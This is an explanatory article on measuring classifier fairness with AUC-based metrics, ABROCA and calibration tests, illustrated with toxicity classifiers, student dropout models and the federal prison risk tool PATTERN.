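In the first version, a harmless sentence with "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more often than not. Yet the subgroup AUC for that term was 0.98, so comparing within-group AUCs would have revealed almost nothing wrong. The repair put most of the pairs in the right order, but harmless sentences with these words still scored far above other harmless sentences, by nearly as much as before. A website with a low threshold would still remove too many of them.

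Artificial sentences are much simpler than real comments, so Borkan and colleagues also released 1.8 million comments from online forums with toxicity labels. Of these, 450,000 had labels for the identities mentioned. Raters found 8% of all comments toxic, compared with 14% of those that mention women and 28% of those that mention gay or lesbian people. Base rates this far apart would badly distort the pinned AUC. With 8% of the full data toxic, the invented classifier would have a pinned AUC of 0.875 for an identity with the same 8% rate and 0.951 for one with a 28% rate.

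Both versions did worse on these comments than on the artificial sentences, and their results differed more between identities. Harmless comments tended to score too high if they mentioned Black, gay or Jewish people, but this tendency was much weaker for comments that mentioned men, Christians or Asian people. The later version did better for most identities on comments under 100 characters, where its developers had added most of the new examples, but its results for comments of all lengths combined had changed little. These comparisons assume that the raters' labels are right. If raters are too quick to call comments about some group toxic, a classifier that copies them will still do well on all five measures.

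### One score for a competition

Borkan and colleagues warned that any single number would probably hide essential information. But a competition needs one number to pick a winner, and in 2019 Jigsaw ran one on Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests. The organisers combined the AUCs for nine identities: male, female, gay or lesbian, Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Black, white, and psychiatric or mental illness. For each of the three kinds of AUC, they took a power mean across the identities,

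*M* = ( (1/9) Σ*s* *m*ₛ^(−5) )^(−1/5),

where *m*ₛ is the AUC for identity *s*. *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) used the same exponent of −5, which gives low values extra influence. The final score was

0.25 × overall AUC + 0.25 × (*M* for subgroup + *M* for BPSN + *M* for BNSP).

Suppose eight identities have a BPSN AUC of 0.95 and the ninth has 0.60. The ordinary average is 0.91 and the power mean is 0.83, so the formula penalises the weak result. But the final score is only 0.03 lower than it would be if all nine had 0.95. A team could recover almost all of that loss by raising the other three parts of the score from 0.95 to 0.99, without improving the ranking of the ninth group's harmless comments.

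The score also weights both directions of error equally. A classifier with a mean BPSN of 0.95 and a mean BNSP of 0.80 gets the same score as one with the two values reversed, although the first misses more abuse and the second flags more harmless comments. The score leaves out the average equality gaps. It also leaves out identities outside the nine, such as transgender people, even though 21% of the comments that mention them were toxic.

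AMI EVALITA 2020's *Evaluation Metrics*, for a contest on detecting misogyny, uses ordinary averages instead, which would give 0.91 despite the weak ninth group. The published formula adds half the overall AUC to half the *sum* of the three averages, so a perfect score is 2 and the overall AUC contributes a quarter of it, the same share as in Jigsaw's formula.

MLE-bench, OpenAI's test of how well AI agents do in old Kaggle competitions, includes this one. A public copy of its grading code turns every prediction into 0 or 1, with a cut-off of 0.5, before computing the AUCs, so the results depend on the cut-off as well as the ranking. A classifier that ranked all comments perfectly but never gave a score above 0.49 would get an AUC of 0.5, the same as chance.

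### Moderation tools and language models since 2025

Pinned AUC is still in use. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues used it in *Lost in Moderation* (2025) to audit five commercial moderation services. They acknowledged its limitations and removed the problem with base rates by ensuring that half of the comments about each group were hateful. On one set of real comments, Perspective's pinned AUCs ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 across eight groups, while those of Google's general language service ranged from 0.45 to 0.73.

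The pinned AUC doesn't show whether a service flags too many sentences or too few, so the audit also reports error rates. On a set of mostly machine-written sentences, Google's service had a pinned AUC of 0.49 for Jewish people. Half of the 400 sentences about them were harmless, but the service flagged 385 of the 400, including at least 185 harmless ones. Perspective flagged too few sentences across the whole set, missing 75% of the hateful ones and flagging only 1% of the harmless ones, despite an AUC of 0.83.

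Auditors who have to pay for every query may settle for a simpler measure. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, estimate the difference between two groups' within-group AUCs by choosing the most informative comments to submit. On a deliberately biased classifier with a gap of about 0.14, they needed 144 queries on average to get within 0.02 of the true gap, compared with 5,956 for a stratified random sample. However, this measure would miss the original problem with "gay".

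Summary scores like the competition's can also mislead. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, study quantization, which makes language models cheaper to run by storing their weights with less precision. They average the three kinds of AUC into a "Bias AUC" and combine it with the overall AUC, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Before quantization, Llama 3.1 8B had a Bias AUC of 0.739 and Gemma 7B had 0.487. The combined scores, 0.741 and 0.490, imply overall AUCs of about 0.75 and 0.50, so Gemma ranked toxic comments above harmless ones no better than chance, whoever they mentioned. Its low Bias AUC therefore doesn't show that it was more biased than Llama. One method of quantization raised Gemma's Bias AUC to 0.551, but it would be wrong to call that a gain in fairness. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026),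 which tests hate speech classifiers, reports the three means separately, so readers can at least see which kind of error is behind a low value.

Chatbots often refuse a request, which leaves no score to rank, so *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compares refusal rates. Raw refusal rates have the same problem as pinned AUC. Some groups appear more often than others in toxic test prompts, so the rates partly reflect the mix of prompts. Among harmless prompts only, Llama 3.1 8B refused most often when the prompt mentioned Jewish people (16%) or Latino people (12%).

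Reward models score a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model. But an answer usually has no label like toxic or non-toxic, and an AUC can't be computed without such labels. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) compares average rewards instead, and finds significant differences between at least 23 of the 28 possible pairs of eight groups in every reward model tested. Such differences could also arise if the answers themselves were better for some groups.

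*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) rules out that explanation by scoring the same answer after each of two prompts that differ only in the race or sex they mention. The reward model systematically gave higher scores after the prompts that mentioned white people or men. The paper reports how often this happened as a "favored rate", which resembles an average equality gap before one half is subtracted. An average equality gap, however, compares random comments from two groups, and those comments may differ in more than the identity they mention.

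## Comparing whole ROC curves between groups

The AUC reduces a curve to one number, so two groups can have equal AUCs while their curves differ almost everywhere, as in the 200-person example. At a threshold of 0.8, group A has a false positive rate of 0.077 and a true positive rate of 0.571, while group B has 0.429 and 0.923. Because the score has only two values, each group's curve consists of two straight lines, one from (0, 0) to the point given by these rates and another from there to (1, 1).

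| False positive rate | True positive rate, group A | True positive rate, group B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.077 | 0.571 | 0.166 | 0.406 |
| 0.317 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0 |
| 0.429 | 0.735 | 0.923 | −0.188 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The curves cross at a false positive rate of 0.317. Group A's curve is higher to the left of that point, and group B's is higher to the right. The area of each region between the curves is half its width times its largest vertical gap. This gives ½ × 0.317 × 0.406 = 0.064 for the left region and ½ × 0.683 × 0.188 = 0.064 for the right. The difference in AUC is one area minus the other, which is 0. The sum of the two areas is about 0.129, and is called the *absolute between-ROC area*, or ABROCA.

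The average gap between the groups' true positive rates is 0.129 when all false positive rates from 0 to 1 are weighted equally. The gap is larger for an agency that can tolerate only a few false positives. It averages 0.25 between false positive rates of 0 and 0.1, and group A has the higher true positive rate throughout that range.

The curves differ because the two groups' base rates differ. The score is still calibrated within both groups, so an ABROCA well above zero does not show that a score misstates anyone's risk.

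### ABROCA in models of student dropout

Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, introduced ABROCA to check models that predict who will drop out of an online course. Teachers may use such predictions for several kinds of help, each with its own cut-off, so the researchers wanted a measure that did not depend on one threshold. They also wanted to stop one group's lead in part of the curve from cancelling the other group's lead elsewhere. They defined

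ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC*b*(*x*) − ROC*c*(*x*)| d*x*,

where ROC*b*(*x*) is the true positive rate of a baseline group, such as men, at a false positive rate of *x*, and ROC*c*(*x*) is the same for a comparison group. ABROCA is never smaller than the difference between the two AUCs, and it equals that difference if the curves do not cross. If both curves stay above the diagonal, it cannot exceed 0.5. (The paper gives its practical range as 0.5 to 1, which is the range for AUC.)

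Gardner and colleagues rebuilt five models from two earlier studies and applied them to 44 massive open online courses. Each model used data from the first three weeks of a course to predict whether a student would drop out before the final week. The researchers trained the models on 3.1 million students from earlier runs of the courses and tested them on 1.1 million students from the latest runs. They used software to guess students' sex from their names and left out anyone whose name was ambiguous.

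| Model | Mean ABROCA, men and women | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (a neural network) | 0.035 | 0.653 |
| Logistic regression | 0.035 | 0.669 |
| Support vector machine | 0.031 | 0.693 |
| Classification tree | 0.028 | 0.715 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.018 | 0.558 |

Naive Bayes had the lowest ABROCA, but it predicted little better than chance. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that adding randomness to the predictions can remove the gap between the groups' curves, so a low ABROCA means little without the AUC. The classification tree is more interesting because it had the highest AUC and the second-lowest ABROCA.

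The correlation between AUC and ABROCA was only 0.03 across all combinations of model and course. Gardner and colleagues take this as initial evidence that a dropout model can be both accurate and fair. ABROCA varied strongly between courses and tended to be larger in those where the share of men was very high or below about 45%.

In one business course, the LSTM's curves for men and women crossed four times. The paper describes these crossings as thresholds at which the model achieves *equalized odds*, meaning that both groups have the same true positive and false positive rates. But the two groups usually reach a crossing at different thresholds. To reach the crossing in the 200-person example, an agency would have to treat as high risk everyone in group A with a score of 0.8 and a random 26% of those with 0.2. In group B, it would treat only a random 74% of those with 0.8 as high risk,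 leaving out some people who scored higher than people it treats as high risk in group A.

Other measures still subtract one group's AUC from another's. Lee, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Consistent Measure of Model Bias*, recommend the "AUC Gap" to teams that build software for maths teaching in low-income middle schools. It is the highest AUC of any group minus the lowest. It works for any number of groups, whereas ABROCA compares two at a time, but it is 0 in the 200-person example. Despite its name, the function in Holistic AI's *holisticai.bias.metrics.abroca*, part of a software library for measuring bias, returns one group's AUC minus the other's, according to its documentation, so it would also give 0 here.

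### What chance does to ABROCA

ABROCA cannot be negative. Even if two groups have identical curves in the whole population, the curves from a sample will differ a little, and every difference adds to the area. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, measured the effect by simulation. They drew two groups of equal size from populations with the same ROC curve and an AUC of 0.8, and repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size.

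The true ABROCA was always zero, but the median estimate was 0.08 with 100 people in the test set, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. With 100 people, the middle 95% of the estimates began at 0.03, so an analyst who read that range as an ordinary confidence interval would wrongly conclude that the groups differed. The medians are roughly proportional to one over the square root of the sample size, so a test set of 200 would typically give about 0.06 by chance, nearly half of the 0.129 in the 200-person example.

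Chance inflates ABROCA most when the true AUCs are close, because the sample curves then cross back and forth. When Borchers and Baker set the AUCs at 0.8 and 0.6, the curves rarely crossed in large samples and ABROCA settled at 0.2, the difference in AUC. ABROCA is therefore least reliable when the AUCs are similar and the curves may cross, which is the situation its inventors designed it for. The inflation was worse when one group or one outcome made up 90% of the data, and worst when the groups and outcomes were both that unbalanced. The simulations included no populations whose curves cross, so they don't show how well ABROCA detects a true crossing.

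Imbalance may explain part of the link that Gardner and colleagues found between ABROCA and the share of men in a course, but it probably doesn't explain their average ABROCA values. Their courses averaged about 25,000 test students, and the square-root pattern implies a chance level of only about 0.005 for balanced groups of that total size.

No standard distribution fits ABROCA, so the usual significance tests do not apply. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025) proposes shuffling the group labels many times and computing ABROCA after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a larger ABROCA than the real labels do. With 1,000 people in the test set, split evenly, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true AUCs were at least 0.1 apart. Even 2,000 people were too few for a difference of 0.05, or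 for a difference of 0.1 when one group or one outcome made up 90% of the data. Many education studies are smaller than this, so a non-significant ABROCA in one of them is weak evidence that a model treats the groups alike.

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, applied such a test to much more data. They used 15.9 million answers to maths questions to audit four neural networks that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. They compared students eligible for free school meals or similar support with other students. ABROCA was 0.018 for three of the networks and 0.023 for the fourth, and none of 200 shuffles gave a value as large as the real one. The gaps are small but not due to chance. They could not include the 71% of students whose eligibility was unknown.

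AKT, the network with the largest ABROCA, was also the most accurate. When Dang and colleagues removed the part that learns how difficult each question is, its AUC fell from 0.807 to 0.766, but the gap between groups also narrowed, with ABROCA falling from 0.023 to 0.018.

ABROCA equalled the difference in AUC to three decimal places for all four networks because the curves hardly crossed. ABROCA is more informative than the AUC difference only when curves cross, so an analyst should report both.

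Dang and colleagues also tested 195 maths skills separately. For a single skill, the median ABROCA was 0.029 with the real labels and 0.018 with shuffled labels. The shuffled figure is as large as the one for three of the networks on the full data. After a correction for the number of tests, 39 skills still showed a significant difference. They call that count an upper bound because here they shuffled individual answers, ignoring that one student's answers tend to be alike.

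### Requiring equality at chosen points

Two continuous ROC curves with the same area must meet somewhere between the two ends, because a curve that was higher all the way would have a larger area. But equal areas do not determine where the curves meet. Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon (2020), in *Learning Fair Scoring Functions*, show why this matters with an invented bank that lends to people with high scores, where a positive is someone who repays.

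People who default have the same distribution of scores in both groups. Among people who repay, most of the first group's scores are close to 1, with a few low ones, while the second group's scores spread out between about 0.6 and 1. The AUC that compares each group's repayers with all defaulters is the same for both groups. Yet if the bank lends only to people who score above 0.85, it turns away 30% of the first group's repayers and 60% of the second group's. The two rates are equal only at a threshold of 0.72, where the bank would turn away 20% of each group's repayers. A cautious bank would not choose that threshold, because it would also accept about a quarter of the people who default.

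Vogel and colleagues therefore compare the groups at particular thresholds. They pick a share α, such as one quarter, and find the threshold that this share of one group's positives reach. Then they check what share of the other group's positives reach it. The difference between the two shares, Δ, is a gap in true positive rates. Doing the same with negatives gives a gap in false positive rates. If all these gaps were zero, the score would satisfy equalized odds at every threshold, and the groups' ROC curves would coincide.

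Vogel and colleagues consider that requirement too strict, because it often ruins the ranking. They train the model to maximise

AUC − Σ*k* λ*k* |Δ*k*|

instead, where the sum covers only a few chosen points and each λ is the weight that the developer gives to equality at that point. A bank that will lend only to high scorers can place all the points there.

They also prove that the gap anywhere between the chosen points is at most the largest gap at those points plus a term that grows with the distance between them. That term is at least as large as the distance, so points one eighth apart still allow an extra gap of at least 12.5 percentage points. A developer who wants a useful guarantee needs many points, or has to check the whole range on test data.

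Vogel and colleagues' experiments used constraint points at one eighth and one quarter, for both positives and negatives. They compared three neural networks on each data set: one unconstrained, one with an AUC constraint, and one with constraints at the chosen points. The AUC constraint was a cross-group comparison like those of Kallus and Zhou. The Bank data record which customers opened a fixed-term deposit, and the groups are people aged 25 to 60 and everyone else. The table gives the gaps at one quarter.

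| Data | Constraint | AUC | Gap among negatives | Gap among positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, by race | None | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| COMPAS, by race | AUC | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| COMPAS, by race | Chosen points | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Adult, by sex | None | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Adult, by sex | AUC | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Adult, by sex | Chosen points | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Bank, by age | None | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
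| Bank, by age | AUC | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Bank, by age | Chosen points | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

In the first row, a threshold that flagged 25% of the other defendants who did not reoffend would flag 57% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend. Either constraint removed most of this gap. The test set had only about 1,900 people, so the remaining differences between the two methods could be due to chance.

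The Adult data more strongly support choosing points. The AUC constraint brought the two cross-group AUCs close together but left a gap of 17 percentage points among people with low incomes and more than doubled the gap among people with high incomes. With the chosen points, both gaps nearly disappeared, but AUC was 0.04 lower.

On the Bank data, the AUC constraint cut the difference between the cross-group AUCs from 0.13 to 0.05, but the gap among positives rose from 4 to 37 percentage points. Anyone who checked only the AUCs would have reported an improvement. With the chosen points, training penalised the gap among positives, but the gap was still 21 percentage points, much larger than with no constraint.

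### The same false positive rate at different scores

ABROCA compares two groups at the same false positive rate, which each group may reach at a different score. An agency that uses one cut-off for everybody does not make this comparison. Shifting all of one group's scores by the same amount leaves its ROC curve unchanged, so ABROCA is 0 for the tool that adds 2 to everyone's score in group B. The constraints of Vogel and colleagues would be affected by such a shift, because they apply one threshold to both groups.

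The two approaches can give very different results on the COMPAS scores. Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2023), in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, computed an ABROCA of 0.016 for Black and white defendants, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.31). ProPublica had objected that Northpointe's smoothed ROC curves hid differences between the groups, but this result suggests that any differences between the curves were small.

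Becker and colleagues, who work for the German credit bureau SCHUFA, also compared the groups at shared thresholds. They used each person's score in turn as the threshold and averaged the gap between the groups in the share of people above it. Among people who did not reoffend, this share was on average 16 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. Among people who did, it was 15 points higher. In the 200-person example, both averages are 0.176, because the gap is 0.352 at a threshold of 0.8 and zero at 0.2.

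ABROCA can mislead readers about which group has the advantage. Becker and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the Adult data to predict high incomes, and its ABROCA for men and women was 0.050. Nearly all of this area was where the women's curve was higher, so the model ranked women against other women more accurately than it ranked men against other men. But whatever threshold was applied to both groups, a smaller share of high-earning women than of high-earning men scored above it. A lender that used the score with one cut-off would therefore turn away a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men.

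ABROCA can also miss a difference between groups when a tool is very accurate. In simulated data, Becker and colleagues raised the scores of both groups' positives further and further above those of the negatives, but raised one group's faster. ABROCA did not reflect the growing gap between the two groups' positives because both curves were already close to the top left corner. That gap matters when there are fewer places than positives, since most places would go to the group with the higher scores.

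## Calibration and error rates against AUC: the federal prison tool PATTERN

The score in the 200-person example is calibrated within both groups and has the same AUC in each, but its error rates and its cross-group AUCs differ. Some of these combinations are unavoidable, and others are specific to the example. The distinction matters for PATTERN, the federal prison tool. The Justice Department called it neutral because its AUCs were similar across races, but later reviews found that people of different races with the same score reoffended at different rates.

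### What equal error rates imply

If equalized odds holds at every threshold, positives have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and so do negatives. The two within-group and two cross-group AUCs then compare the same two distributions, so all four are equal.

The converse fails, as eight invented people show:

| | Negatives | Positives |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Group B | 1, 3 | 2, 4 |

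Each positive in group A scores higher than the negative with a 1 and ties with the negative with a 3, so the AUC is 0.75. In group B, the positive with a 2 scores higher than one of the two negatives and the positive with a 4 scores higher than both, so the AUC is again 0.75. The cross-group AUCs are also 0.75 because the negatives have the same scores in both groups. But a threshold of 3 flags both of group A's positives and only one of group B's, while a threshold of 4 flags none of group A's and one of group B's.

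Equalized odds at a single threshold guarantees much less, because it fixes only one point on each group's ROC curve.

Calibration within groups does not guarantee equal error rates or equal AUCs. The table compares the original score for the 200 people with two alternatives. The first gives a score of 0.8 to 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives in each group, and 0.2 to everyone else. The second gives everyone in group A a score of 0.35, the group's base rate, and leaves group B's scores unchanged.

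| Score | Calibrated within groups | False positive rate at a threshold of 0.5, A / B | AUC within A / within B | xAUC(A, B) / xAUC(B, A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 8% / 43% | 0.747 / 0.747 | 0.571 / 0.923 |
| Same error rates in both groups | No | 20% / 20% | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.80 / 0.80 |
| Base rate for everyone in A | Yes | 0% / 43% | 0.50 / 0.747 | 0.571 / 0.923 |

The score with equal error rates satisfies equalized odds and passes every test based on AUC, but it still shows differential prediction, meaning that the same score corresponds to a different rate of positives in each group. Among people with a score of 0.8, 28 of 41 in group A are positives (68%), compared with 52 of 59 in group B (88%).

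### Why the criteria conflict

Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) contains a short identity that explains the conflict. Write π for the base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. For any group and any threshold that flags at least one positive,

FPR = π/(1 − π) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

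The derivation starts with the true positives, who make up π(1 − FNR) of the group. For each true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Multiplying the two gives the false positives as a share of the whole group, and dividing the product by 1 − π gives them as a share of the negatives.

In the 200-person example, the positive predictive value (PPV) at a threshold of 0.5 is 80% in both groups, so (1 − PPV)/PPV is 0.25 in both. The false negative rate is 42.9% in group A and 7.7% in group B. The identity gives a false positive rate of 0.35/0.65 × 0.25 × 0.571 = 7.7% in group A and 0.65/0.35 × 0.25 × 0.923 = 42.9% in group B. These rates match the counts.

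If two groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool produces no false positives.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related theorem that needs no threshold. They consider three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, the average score of positives is the same in both groups, and so is the average score of negatives. A score can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect.

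The proof is brief. If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to its number of positives. Let *y* be the average score among positives and *x* the average among negatives. Then π*y* + (1 − π)*x* = π, which rearranges to

*x* = π/(1 − π) × (1 − *y*).

If *x* and *y* are the same in two groups with different values of π, the equation can hold in both only when *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, so that every positive scores 1 and every negative scores 0. In the 200-person example, positives average 0.543 in group A and 0.754 in group B, and negatives average 0.246 and 0.457. Equalized odds at every threshold would make each average the same in both groups, so the theorem also rules out combining that condition with calibration, unless π is the same in both groups or the scores predict perfectly.

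Neither result involves AUC. A calibrated score can have the same AUC in each group even when the groups' base rates differ, as the original score does, so equal AUCs do not show which of the conflicting criteria a tool meets.

### What a PATTERN score decides

The First Step Act of 2018 required the Justice Department to rate the risk that each federal prisoner will reoffend. PATTERN does this by adding up points on separate scales for men and women and for general and violent reoffending. On the men's general scale, a man under 26 gets 35 points for his age and a man over 60 gets none. A long criminal record can add as many as 40 points, and completing 11 or more programmes subtracts 12. Totals run from −22 to 109, and since 2022 a total of 5 or less has meant minimum risk, 6 to 39 low, 40 to 54 medium, and 55 or more high. *Federal Prisons* (2026), a GAO audit for Congress, reports that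 age has so much weight that a 26-year-old man cannot be rated minimum risk whatever he does.

The line between low and medium matters most. Prisoners whose offences do not disqualify them earn 10 days of credit towards an earlier release or transfer for every 30 days in the scheme. They earn 15 days if they stay at minimum or low risk on both the general and the violence scales over two assessments. People rated medium or high must petition the warden before they can use their credits.

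"General" reoffending means a new arrest, except for most traffic offences, or a return to federal custody within three years of release. "Violent" reoffending means a new arrest for an act of violence.

### The claim of neutrality

The Department of Justice's *The First Step Act of 2018* (2020) claims that PATTERN is neutral. For general reoffending among men, it reports AUCs of 0.81 for white people, 0.78 for African Americans, 0.78 for Hispanic people and 0.83 for "other". Among women, the four AUCs range from 0.76 to 0.81. The department also removed two factors that might carry racial bias, age at first arrest or conviction and voluntary surrender, which reduced predictive accuracy by about 1%.

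The single AUC of 0.83 for the "Other" category covered both Asian and Native American people. Later reviews separated the two groups and found that the tool overstated risk for one and understated it for the other.

The First Step Act requires the department to run a different test, which checks calibration by comparing reoffending rates among "similarly classified prisoners" from different demographic groups. PATTERN's points are not probabilities and so cannot be compared directly with outcome rates, but reviewers can check whether prisoners with the same number of points reoffend at the same rate in every group.

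### The four regressions

A 2021 review from the Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs did this with four logistic regressions for each of the four scales. The regressions are "nested", meaning the simpler ones are special cases of the more complex ones.

1. Model 1 predicts reoffending from race and ethnicity alone, with white people as the reference group. It measures how far the groups' outcomes differ before anyone looks at the score.
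2. Model 2 uses only the PATTERN score and tests whether the score predicts reoffending at all.
3. Model 3 uses both. If a group's coefficient is still different from zero, its members reoffend more or less often than white people with the same score.
4. Model 4 adds an interaction between race and score, to test whether that difference changes as the score rises.

The results for 63,848 men released in the 2014 and 2015 fiscal years show how to read the models. The table gives the odds of reoffending relative to white men:

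| Group | Model 1: race only | Model 3: race and score |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.85 | 0.98 |
| Hispanic | 1.13 | 0.90 |
| Native American | 3.86 | 2.08 |
| Asian | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Black men had 85% higher odds of reoffending than white men overall, but among men with the same score the difference nearly disappeared and was not statistically significant. Hispanic and Asian men had lower odds than white men with the same score, so the tool overpredicted their risk relative to white men. Native American men had twice the odds of white men with the same score, so the tool underpredicted their risk. In Model 2, each point on the scale multiplied the odds by 1.06, or by about 1.8 for ten points. The interactions in Model 4 changed little, since only the one for Asian men was significant and it was small.

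The results for women were different. On average, Black women reoffended 5.8 percentage points less often than white women with the same score, and the gap for Hispanic women was about the same. The gap was wider at the score that then separated low from medium risk, where about 54% of white women reoffended, compared with 44% of Black and Hispanic women.

The reviewers calculated that subtracting 6.1 points from every Black woman's score would remove the average difference. A woman can lower her own score by about that much by completing four to ten prison programmes. Subtracting the same number from every score in a group does not change the AUC within that group, so the department's AUC table could not have shown the problem.

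The Justice Department had meanwhile found scoring and coding errors in PATTERN and rebuilt it as version 1.3. To check whether the rebuild had caused the differential prediction, the reviewers also ran the regressions on the original 2019 data for version 1.2. They got much the same results, so the differential prediction was already present when the department called the tool neutral.

### The 2019 release cohort

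The fullest results come from the 2024 review by the National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency. It covers 40,293 people (35,136 men and 5,157 women) released in the year ending September 2019. PATTERN was not yet in use, so the reviewers used prison records to calculate what each person would have scored. Scores from the last assessment before release gave AUCs between 0.745 and 0.776 across the four scales and follow-up periods of one, two and three years.

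The next table shows results for the men's general scale after three years. For the error rates, a medium or high rating counts as a positive prediction. The last row compares each group with white men who had the same score.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10,869 | 14,750 | 7,514 | 1,421 | 582 |
| Base rate | 43% | 50% | 42% | 72% | 28% |
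| AUC | 0.799 | 0.753 | 0.768 | 0.734 | 0.860 |
| Positive predictive value | 72% | 66% | 66% | 83% | 67% |
| False positive rate | 19% | 41% | 23% | 41% | 12% |
| False negative rate | 37% | 23% | 39% | 25% | 37% |
| Reoffending at the same score, percentage points | – | −6.6 | −4.3 | +12.5 | −9.3 |

AUC does not indicate whether the tool overpredicts or underpredicts a group's risk, which the last row shows. The tool overpredicts risk for Asian men, for whom AUC is highest, and for Black men, for whom it is among the lowest. It underpredicts risk for Native American men, although their AUC is close to that for Black men.

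The review's counts by risk level show what this means for the ratings people would have received:

| Rating | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 12% | 7% | 7% | 12% | 3% |
| Low | 32% | 30% | 31% | 56% | 20% |
| Medium | 63% | 55% | 58% | 78% | 53% |
| High | 80% | 76% | 76% | 87% | 80% |

55% of Black men rated medium risk reoffended, about the same as the 56% of Native American men rated low risk, but only men rated low risk earn credits at the faster rate. In Broward County, by contrast, Black defendants reoffended slightly more often than white defendants with the same COMPAS risk level.

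False positive rates differ even more. Among men who did not reoffend, Black men were more than twice as likely as white men to have a medium or high rating. The reviewers put less weight on this gap because error rates and predictive values cannot all be equal across groups when base rates differ. They cite the view that such gaps often reflect the populations more than the algorithm.

Base rates explain only part of this gap, however. Suppose the higher-risk group included every Black man rated high but only a random quarter of those rated medium. The label's predictive value for Black men would rise from 66% to 72%, the same as for white men, and their false positive rate would fall from 41% to 21%, close to the white men's 19%. But their false negative rate would rise from 23% to 47%, well above the white men's 37%. Making the label equally reliable for both races would therefore remove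 most of the gap in false positive rates, but the criteria would still conflict because the false negative rates would differ.

The same counts give a rough estimate of the cross-group AUCs, which the review does not report. If we rank men only by their four risk levels, the AUC is 0.77 among white men and 0.73 among Black men. The probability that a white man who reoffended is ranked as higher risk than a Black man who did not is 0.63, while the probability for a Black man who reoffended and a white man who did not is 0.84. This gap of 0.21 matches the one Kallus and Zhou found with their own score on the COMPAS data. Their score was well calibrated for both races and PATTERN is not, so we can infer little about calibration from the size of the gap.

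The women's general scale is the plainest case of equal AUCs hiding a difference:

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2,112 | 1,237 | 1,464 | 248 | 96 |
| Base rate | 34% | 27% | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| AUC | 0.775 | 0.783 | 0.759 | 0.732 | 0.860 |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 54% | 57% | 80% | 91% |
| False positive rate | 11% | 13% | 9% | 11% | 1% |
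| False negative rate | 64% | 57% | 69% | 64% | 38% |
| Reoffending at the same score, percentage points | – | −7.9 | −4.4 | +11.1 | −9.9 |

PATTERN's AUC is slightly higher for Black women than for white women, but Black women reoffended 7.9 percentage points less often than white women with the same score. Black women had almost the same average score as white women (20.5 and 20.3) despite a much lower base rate of reoffending.

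Differences in base rates cannot excuse Black women's higher false positive rate. If a medium or high rating had been as reliable for Black women as for white women, with the false negative rate unchanged, Chouldechova's identity implies that Black women's false positive rate would have been about 9%, below the white women's 11%. The figure for Asian women is uncertain because there were only 96 and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.058).

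Overprediction for Black people has also grown, while the AUCs have barely moved:

| Release year | AUC, white men | AUC, Black men | Overprediction, Black men | Overprediction, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | 0.797 | 0.756 | 0.5 points | 5.8 points |
| 2016 | 0.802 | 0.768 | 2.1 points | 7.1 points |
| 2017 | 0.808 | 0.766 | 3.0 points | 6.4 points |
| 2019 | 0.799 | 0.753 | 6.6 points | 7.9 points |

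Someone who tracked only the AUCs would have concluded that little had changed for Black men. The reviewers suggest that changes in each group's arrest rates over time may have contributed. That cannot be the whole explanation for Black women, because the tool already overpredicted their risk in the data its developers used to build it.

### The violence scales err the other way

On the violence scales, PATTERN underpredicts risk for Black people. Among men released between 2014 and 2017, Black men were rearrested for violence 4 to 5 percentage points more often than white men with the same score. In the 2019 cohort the difference was 4.9 points. PATTERN underpredicted Black women's risk by 1 to 2 points in most cohorts, and in the 2017 cohort the underprediction was not statistically significant.

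In 2019, the AUC for Black men was 0.046 lower than for white men on both the violence scale (0.744 compared with 0.790) and the general scale. The same difference in AUC accompanied underprediction on one scale and overprediction on the other.

On the violence scale, too, Black men fare worse by error rates and white men fare worse by calibration. Among men with no new arrest for violence, 47% of Black men had a medium or high rating, compared with 29% of white men. But a medium or high rating was followed by an arrest for violence more often for Black men (36%) than for white men (27%). Raising Black men's scores to correct the underprediction would further increase their false positive rate, and more of them would lose the extra credits.

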